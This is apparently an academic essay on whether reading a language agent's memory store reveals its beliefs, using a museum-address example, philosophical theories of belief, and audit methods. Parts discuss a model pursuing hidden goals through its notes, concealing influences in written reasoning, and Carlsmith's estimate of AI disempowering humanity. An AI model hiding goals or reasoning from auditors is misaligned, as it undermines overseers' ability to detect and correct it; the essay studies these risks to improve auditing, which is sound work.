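### Separate maps for separate tasks

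Egan argues that the trouble comes from assuming that a single set of beliefs guides everything a believer does. His main example is from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the railway were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis thought his beliefs were in fragments, so that they appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

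In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points one way for north when he is on Nassau Street and another way when he is on the train, and each time he acts on a consistent picture. Egan argues that giving Lewis a single, contradictory set of beliefs would get this behaviour wrong, because he doesn't wander about as if Princeton had an impossible layout. Borrowing an image from Seth Yalcin, Egan compares such a person's beliefs to an atlas from which they select different maps. Similarly, the museum agent uses one address for the taxi and the other for the guide, rather than looking for a building that is on two streets at once.

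It isn't enough to list the maps, as Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, show with a pair of witnesses. One confidently picks bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist to draw a beardless face. The other does the reverse. "Believes both" describes them equally well and predicts neither. Elga and Rayo therefore use access tables, which pair each kind of choice with the information available for it. The museum agent's might look like this:

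| Situation | Address available |
|---|---|
| Someone asks where the museum is | 51st Street |
| The agent orders a taxi there | 51st Street |
| The agent writes a guide to museums | 53rd Street |
| The search misses the note | 53rd Street |

The last row doesn't quite fit the table, because Elga and Rayo's rows describe choices the agent faces, and a failed search is an event inside the system. A stricter table would list the kinds of request that tend to make the search fail.

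The table fits what researchers have found about how networks recall facts. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. Similarly, we can use the table to credit the agent with the information that the museum is on 53rd Street even if the network constructs that answer anew each time.

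The division in the museum agent's behaviour doesn't follow the division between its two stores, which is a reason not to identify its fragments with those stores. It had the same note in its context and the same weights when it ordered the taxi and when it wrote the guide, yet it used different addresses. It could even use both addresses in one reply. Egan takes a similar example from Robert Stalnaker, in which a chess player plays shrewdly while giving his classmates terrible advice. The agent's case supports Elga and Rayo, who stay neutral about the mechanism behind fragmentation, over *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum 2021), which treats fragmentation as a matter of how a mind stores information.

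Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that some ways of forming beliefs make it better for a mind to be fragmented, even if it has unlimited processing power. Elga and Rayo take Egan to mean mechanisms, like perception, that form beliefs immediately but not perfectly reliably. A program that writes down whatever users tell it is arguably such a mechanism. If the agent keeps users' remarks apart from well-established knowledge, one bad remark can't corrupt everything else. But it gets the full benefit only if it compares the remarks with that knowledge at some point.

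The main danger is triviality. With enough fragments, the model can fit any behaviour, and Egan worries that it would then just redescribe what the agent does. Elga and Rayo answer that the rows should be fine enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions but coarse enough to be systematic. This suggests a test for the museum agent. If it really uses its notes for errands and its weights for public writing, it should do the same with a restaurant whose address is wrong in the file. If its choice of address instead depends on small differences in wording, the table only records what it did.

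### In between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel would resist choosing between the two stores. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely judge one thing but are disposed to act quite differently. One is Juliet, who argues with conviction that the races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. It isn't quite right to say either that she has the belief in equality or that she lacks it. His earlier paper, *In Between* (2001), suggests that such cases are common and that representationalist and probability-based accounts of belief handle them badly.

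On this view, the museum agent is in between believing and not believing that the museum is on 51st Street, and likewise for 53rd. This is different from being unsure. Elga and Rayo point out that an unsure witness would hesitate or express doubt, whereas the witness in their example is confident both times. The museum agent doesn't hesitate either.

Some philosophers would try to settle a case like Juliet's by giving priority to one kind of evidence. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes intellectualism as the view that people whose speech and action conflict believe what they say. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, instead emphasizes action, arguing that people must also live by a claim to believe it fully. Neither rule decides the museum case, because the agent says both addresses, depending on whether it has the note, and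 acts on both.

An obvious objection is that "in between" is too uninformative, since it applies equally well to an agent with the reverse habits, which would send its taxis to 53rd Street and print 51st in its guides. A defender can reply that the phrase was never meant to replace a description of the agent's dispositions, and that once we have that description, there is nothing more to learn about what the agent believes. Elga and Rayo largely agree. They deny that having information available in one situation is enough for believing it, and say we should attribute a belief when the access table predicts enough of the dispositions people associate with that belief. The museum agent's table can therefore be detailed and exact even if we can't comfortably say that the agent believes either address.

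### Going along with the note

On all these views, the taxi order is a sign of what the agent believes, but people often act on claims that they don't believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes believing something, which is a disposition to feel that it is true, from accepting it, which is a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer may accept during a trial that a client is innocent while believing otherwise.

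Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), distinguishes belief from acceptance by how they work. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across tasks, while acceptance can change with the task for practical reasons. A cautious builder might plan as if costs will be at the top of the estimated range, but use a lower figure when betting on the actual cost. Bratman's version is easier to apply to a language model than one based on feeling, since nobody knows whether a model feels anything.

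A model told to answer only from a document has a practical reason of this kind. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, three of the five models switched almost completely between the document and their own knowledge when the instructions changed. An attitude that an instruction can switch on and off looks much more like acceptance than belief. If the museum agent's instructions tell it to rely on its notes, it may believe that the museum is on 53rd Street and merely accept that it is on 51st.

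Behaviour is also weak evidence of an agent's beliefs unless we know what the agent wants. If it only wants to follow its notes, sending the taxi to 51st Street would satisfy it wherever the museum was, so the order wouldn't show where it believes the museum is.

Acceptance is a less convincing explanation when there is no instruction. The lawyer who assumes a client's innocence in court might not trust the same client with the house keys, and ordering a real taxi is more like handing over the keys. Someone who accepted the note without believing it would probably check the address or mention a doubt before sending the user across town. An agent that does neither shows little sign of holding a different view. A researcher could look for one by asking the agent, with the note still in the context, whether the note is correct.

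### The verdicts, and an easier case

The table compares the museum's address with a private fact from the same store, that the user has a broken ankle. It shows what the agent believed before anyone asked, according to each view.

| View | The museum's address | The user's broken ankle |
|---|---|---|
| The stored sentence is the belief | 51st Street | Believes it |
| The weights hold the belief | 53rd Street | No standing belief |
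| Dispositions of the whole agent | Whichever address guides most of its actions, or neither | Believes it, if the search usually finds the note |
| Clark and Chalmers's conditions | A borderline case for 51st Street, and a similar one for 53rd | Close to Otto's case |
| Fragments | 51st Street for some tasks, 53rd for others | One belief, available when the search finds the note |
| In-between belief | Not fully either | Close to full belief |
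| Belief and acceptance | 53rd Street, if instructions explain the taxi order | Believes it, unless it is only following instructions |

The views disagree much less about the ankle because the weights contain nothing about this particular user. If a researcher deletes the note, the agent has no other answer to fall back on, unlike in the museum case, so it asks, guesses, or plans as it would for anyone. Otto likewise has no memory that competes with his notebook, so Clark and Chalmers's argument applies to the agent almost as strongly as it does to him.

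Only someone who puts all of the agent's beliefs in the weights has to deny that it has a standing belief about the user's broken ankle. That denial is hard to accept, because the agent has ordered cars to the door for weeks and rejected every restaurant with stairs. The weights do supply the reasoning that connects a broken ankle to trouble with stairs, which nothing in the memory store explains. But they hold no competing fact about this user's ankle, so if the agent believes anything about it, the sentence in the memory store is the only plausible place to find that belief.

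## Whether reading the memory reveals what the agent believes

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an auditor can find out what a language agent believes by reading its memory file. They call language agents interpretable because the agents' beliefs, desires and plans are sentences in natural language, and because the program around the model determines what each kind of sentence does. They accept that nobody can read the network that turns those sentences into a plan, but they don't think an observer needs to, any more than an observer needs to read a person's neurons.

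Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper relies heavily on the claim that reading an agent's memory reveals what it believes. They start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that humanity permanently loses control to an AI system with general, human-level abilities, if someone builds one. Carlsmith multiplies four probabilities to get about 10%: that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do (0.4), that some systems meet inputs that trigger power-seeking (0.65), that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (0.95). In one illustration, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the first three to 0.04, 0.325 and 0.04, which gives 0.05%. They lower the third because people can more easily detect and disable an agent whose plans they can read. Leaving it at 0.4 would give 0.5%, so readable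 files account for a tenfold reduction.

Their argument only needs agents that behave as though they had beliefs. An auditor can therefore leave aside the dispute between theories of belief and count as a belief any information that guides what the agent does. For the file to reveal an agent's beliefs in this sense, four conditions have to hold:

1. The store is complete, so that whatever guides the agent is in it.
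2. The agent uses the sentences in the store.
3. The sentences mean what they appear to mean.
4. The model writes them sincerely, to record what it will act on and not to satisfy a reader.

### Idle sentences and unstored beliefs

When the first two conditions fail, the auditor makes two different errors. The auditor may credit the agent with a belief because a sentence is in the store, even though that sentence never guides the agent. Or the auditor may miss information that the agent acts on because it isn't in the store. Both errors occur with the museum agent's guide. The auditor reads "51st Street" in the store, but the agent is using 53rd Street, which the store doesn't mention.

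Suppose an auditor lists 200 claims that might matter to an agent's work and tests which ones guide its actions. The table gives invented results for two agents.

| Agent | In the file and acted on | In the file but idle | Acted on but not in the file | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | 30 | 20 | 10 | 140 |
| Research assistant | 45 | 5 | 105 | 45 |

Each file contains 50 claims. Someone who read only the travel assistant's file would be wrong about 20 of them but would learn 30 of the 40 claims that guide the agent. The research assistant's file looks better if the auditor checks it line by line, since 45 of its 50 claims guide the agent. But 150 claims guide that agent, and a line-by-line check can't reveal the 105 that the file leaves out.

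The two errors also cause different harms. An auditor who finds a note about a user's pollen allergy may be reassured while the agent goes on recommending picnics in open fields. When a belief isn't stored, the auditor has nothing in the memory to find or correct. For example, the agents that numbered January as month 1 by default had no note about that convention.

Idle sentences seem to be common in coding work. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 recorded attempts to repair software by agents with three different memory systems. A language model read each record and judged whether the agent had acted on a memory, followed it to a fuller version, or mentioned it. An action counted only if something tied it to that memory, such as a fact the agent had no other source for. Most of the memories that reached the context were irrelevant to the task. Agents left between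 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system, and about half or more of those unused memories contained something new to the agent.

Some of these memories may have had effects that the record doesn't show. Agents first acted on 52% of the memories they used after the step at which the memory arrived, so an auditor who looked only at the agent's next move would have missed these delayed effects. Many of the memories were also lessons from other repairs, and general lessons tend to influence agents less than specific records do.

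Agents sometimes fail to use a fact in memory even when the task requires it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, told agents facts such as the size of an agreed refund, changed some of them in a later session, and then set tasks that required the latest value. In 55 cases, a similarity search put the latest value in the agent's context, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the automatic check could miss a value that the agent had reformatted. The search also tended to return old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. Some of the agents that didn't act on the latest value may therefore have used an outdated one, and an auditor reading the same notes couldn't have predicted which value an agent would use.

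Some tools now report on each memory separately. After every turn, the audit in *MemoSync* (2026) gives each memory that entered the context one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped what the agent did, it didn't apply, or it had no visible effect. In the paper's example, a coding agent has a stored rule that amounts of money must be written as a whole number of cents, and the audit finds that the agent's charge for a $12.50 test order breaks the rule. The tool also marks whether each verdict comes from the agent's own citations or from a separate review of the conversation, which can find violations the agent didn't mention.

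### Sentences that don't mean what they appear to mean

A program that stores every sentence in negated form, as in the earlier example, would also mislead auditors. Suppose such an agent's task list contains "Do not book a table for Friday". An auditor who reads it will expect no booking, but the agent will book the table.

A defender of the audit claim can reply, as before, that the agent's architecture supplies a translation. This is a good reply to the example, because the negating function is a few lines of code that anyone can inspect. But the auditor then has to read the program as well as the file.

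The reply is weaker when the model itself changes a note's meaning, because the change then appears nowhere in the code. In the experiments on personal habits, a note that a user liked to skim novels had much the same effect on agents as an instruction to hurry. An auditor who knew the whole program could still mistake the note for a harmless remark about reading. A note's wording can also hide where it came from, for example when a memory system records a rumour as fact.

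### Whether the model could keep a secret

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether the model inside an agent could have goals of its own and slip them into the plans it writes. They think doing so would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and it has no information about the program around it, so it has no incentive to mislead and no way to tell which answers would further its goals. And because the weights stay fixed while the agent runs, the model could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where it wouldn't be secret.

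The claim about what the model knows fits Smallville, where the program prompted a general chat model to rate memories or predict what Klaus would do next. It doesn't fit much of the agent work of 2026, because developers now train models directly on agent tasks, rewarding them for getting things done with tools, and the model's instructions describe its tools and files. In Luo and colleagues' training, the reward for completing a task applied to every word the model produced, including those in its memory files. A model trained this way has had a lot of practice writing notes that steer its own later actions.

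This removes one reason to think that such models couldn't act on hidden goals, though it doesn't show that they have any. The same training discourages some false notes, because an agent that misrecorded a customer's requirements would tend to lose its reward. But the reward depends only on whether the notes work for the model, not on whether a human auditor could understand them.

The argument from fixed weights is stronger, but it has a gap. The model doesn't need to store a plan that it can work out again each time. If training left a model inclined to favour a certain supplier, the agent could do so in every session without writing anything about it in its file. But it couldn't use private details from earlier sessions without recording them somewhere. So fixed weights limit the secret plans an agent can carry out, but don't rule them all out.

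Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest safeguards that don't depend on the model's ignorance. A second model could grade each plan for danger and stop the agent if it judged the plan too dangerous. Methods for probing a model's inner beliefs could also make deception harder.

### Questions, edits and a change of model

The easiest way to improve on reading the memory file is to ask the model, without access to the file, questions that test the file's claims about the shared world. If the answers differ from the file, the auditor knows that the agent has two conflicting sources to choose from. This method works less well for finding beliefs that aren't in the file, because the auditor has to think of the right question.

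The auditor can also run the intervention test by deleting a sentence, but the result is ambiguous if the agent's behaviour stays the same. *MeClear* (2026), a method for removing harmful memories, treats effects near zero as inconclusive because another memory may supply the same information. The weights can also supply it. Suppose the museum note correctly gave 53rd Street. Even if the agent had been taking the address from the note every time, deleting the note would not change its behaviour, because the address is also in the weights.

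Replacing the address with 57th Street, as in the earlier version of the test, would show whether the agent acts on its file. Negating the sentence is a slightly different test. An agent acting on a file that contains "The museum is not on 53rd Street" has to look for another address or ask, so an agent that still goes to 53rd Street without comment is not acting on the file.

Another test keeps the store and changes the model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that this already happens in ordinary use, because a store may accumulate for months or years before a new model inherits it. If the agent behaves as before, the store probably explains the behaviour, but only if the two models would have behaved differently without it. The museum's address doesn't meet that condition, because almost any current model knows it. The guide would probably still give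 53rd Street after the change, although no note contains that address. The test is more informative for private facts and for claims on which the models' closed-book answers differ.

Changing the model can also show whether the memories' effect depends on which model reads them. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own. The paper suggests that memories may contain biases specific to the model that wrote them. If so, an auditor may also interpret them differently from the agent.

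The auditor needs to repeat this test several times. Mishra and Mishra changed the model that acted but kept the same model running the memory system. On tasks that used updated facts and similarity search, success rates ranged from 30% to 95% across three acting models. But repeating the experiment with the same model could change a result by as much as 45 points, so chance may explain much of that range.

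### Ranking memories by their effects

Testing every sentence by hand is impractical in a large store, so some researchers have automated the process. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a model answer each question with no memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. The memory's utility is

utility = score with the memory − score without it

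The altered version tests whether the benefit survives a change to the memory. On 87 questions about long conversations, average utility was +0.307 for useful memories, −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for planted misleading ones. The full method selected no misleading memories, but this is less impressive because it used labels that marked them as harmful.

Misleading memories may have more influence than the small negative figure suggests. Without memory, the model succeeded on only 3.4% of the questions, so a false memory seldom had a right answer to spoil. A memory that replaced one wrong answer with another could have a utility of zero and still completely determine the answer. An auditor who wants to know what guides the agent should therefore measure whether memory changes its answers, as well as whether it makes them worse.

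*MemAudit* (2026) starts with a record of an agent's harmful behaviour. Using the memory store and a way to replay the agent, it searches for a small set of memories whose removal reduces the harm. This suits an auditor who is investigating an incident, but the method can't be used until harmful behaviour has occurred.

All of these methods rerun the model. An auditor who has only a log of which memories the program retrieved and whether each task succeeded may be unable to learn what any single memory contributed. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that a log of any length is insufficient if the program always retrieves the same number of memories.

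Suppose an agent has four memories, and its program retrieves two for each task. The agent succeeds 40% of the time, whichever two it gets. It might succeed 20% of the time with no memories and gain 10 percentage points from each one retrieved, or it might succeed 40% of the time with none because the memories have no effect. The log fits both explanations. If the program sometimes retrieved one memory and sometimes three, the success rates would be 30% and 50% under the first explanation, and 40% in both cases under the second.

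Behnam therefore varies how many memories the program retrieves and favours relevant ones that it has seldom used. On one set of questions, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from the log from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) also intervenes on retrieval to identify what memories contribute. The proof applies only to logs that record just success or failure. A log showing that the taxi went to 51st Street is much better evidence, because the destination itself suggests that the program used the note.

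### An agent that acts only through its written beliefs

A developer can also design an agent so that it has to rely on what it writes down. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, call the model twice at each step of a task. In the first call, the model receives its previous written beliefs, its last action and the result, and writes new beliefs. In the second, it chooses an action from the new beliefs and the task instructions alone:

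bₜ ~ π(· | I, bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ π(· | I, bₜ)

Here π is the model, I the instructions, b the written beliefs, a an action and o the observation that follows it. The symbol ~ means that the model generates the left side from the right side. By design, an earlier event can affect the current action only if bₜ carries some trace of it, so the store is complete for information gained during the task.

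Lidayan and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on five tasks, such as working out a secret code or diagnosing a customer's faulty device. The beliefs were readable and often showed why an agent failed. Some left out information. Others contained reasoning mistakes, such as assuming that a code couldn't repeat a digit, or memories of moves that had never happened. Once an error was written down, the models tended to carry it forward until an observation contradicted it. An auditor who read the beliefs could have found such errors before the agent failed.

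This transparent design reduced success by up to 17% for Gemini, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 58% for DeepSeek R1, compared with the same models working from the full history. It also does not address parametric knowledge. An agent that has to guess a city still gets its geography from the weights, and a museum agent built this way could read "51st Street" in its beliefs and write "53rd" in the guide.

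Further training that rewarded good beliefs directly recovered some of the lost performance. In a game about a three-character combination lock, the grader calculated which characters were still possible at each position, then scored a belief 1 if it matched exactly and 0 otherwise. The trained 7-billion-weight model averaged 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 without belief grading and 9.7 when trained with the full history. This kind of training helps an auditor because it rewards accurate beliefs as well as winning.

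Few real tasks have such an answer key, so for a programming task, Lidayan and colleagues instead scored a belief by how well the same model could use it to reconstruct the latest observation. Agents trained this way passed 47.9% of the tests on their code, compared with 45.5% for agents trained without grading and 51.9% for agents with the full history. This reward favors beliefs that the model can decode, so in principle it could encourage a shorthand that people can't read. The researchers don't report this happening. In a separate question-answering task without grading, the trained models' beliefs were still readable.

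### Written reasoning and internal probes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor a second text to read. To check whether this reasoning reflects the model's actual reasons, researchers add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they look for any mention of the hint in its reasoning.

How often models disclose what influenced their answers varies a lot. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models concealed biases even on ordinary questions with no planted hint. Models trained to reason at length generally did so less often, but still did sometimes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really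 Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give little weight to an early result of this kind. They say that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and that the models in language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts. But a wrong memory sentence is a lot like a biased prompt. The note about 51st Street could change the agent's answer much as the professor's opinion does, and the agent's reasoning might never mention the note.

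Probes avoid the problem of misleading text by reading the network's activity directly. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes could identify a model's final answer much earlier than a monitor that read the written reasoning. The difference was greatest for easy questions that only required recall, and asking for a museum's address is that kind of question. On hard questions, the written steps looked more like genuine reasoning.

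But a probe can't show that the agent will act on the information the probe detects. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a 20-billion-weight model finding its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it held the key. The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings in separate queries. In three cases they single out, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered that a wall blocked that direction.

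Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice partway through its reasoning. Adding a sentence that endorsed its second choice always switched its preferred action when its confidence in the first choice was below 70%, and did so 62.5% of the time when its confidence was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the action in 9.6% of cases. Pushing the network's activity in a direction associated with another action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Other internal edits might work better, but in this experiment adding text was more effective than changing the network's activity.

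That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to audit agents by reading text. However, the model typically settled on an action about halfway through its reasoning, and nearly always before it stated one, so text that strongly influences a model may still not fully explain why it acts.

### What a reader can learn from the file

Reading the memory is most informative about private facts. Mishra and Mishra checked that the facts their agents needed did not appear in the later task or its tools. Without memory, the agents completed none of the tasks that depended on those facts, in any of nine combinations of subject and difficulty. So if an auditor reads the whole store and finds nothing about a user's health, the agent has no record of it from earlier sessions to act on, though it can still guess or infer something from other notes.

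This works only if the auditor reads everything the agent can write to and later read. Luo and colleagues' agents kept their notes in ordinary files among their other work, and an agent with a calendar or an email account could leave information there too. If the auditor checks only the official memory file, the absence of a fact shows much less.

Finding a private fact in the store shows only that the fact was available to the agent if the search found it, and what the agent might do if it used the fact. An auditor can then decide which sentences to test, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were false.

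The file also shows only its present contents. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) notes that users who can see a store at all see it at one moment, without what the program has discarded. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that unless the program has recorded where entries came from, an auditor can inspect the current state but can't reconstruct the basis for a past action. If someone corrects the museum's address on Tuesday, a person who reads the file on Wednesday won't learn why the taxi went to 51st Street on Monday. A saved copy of the model's context from when it ordered the taxi would show whether the wrong address was in it.
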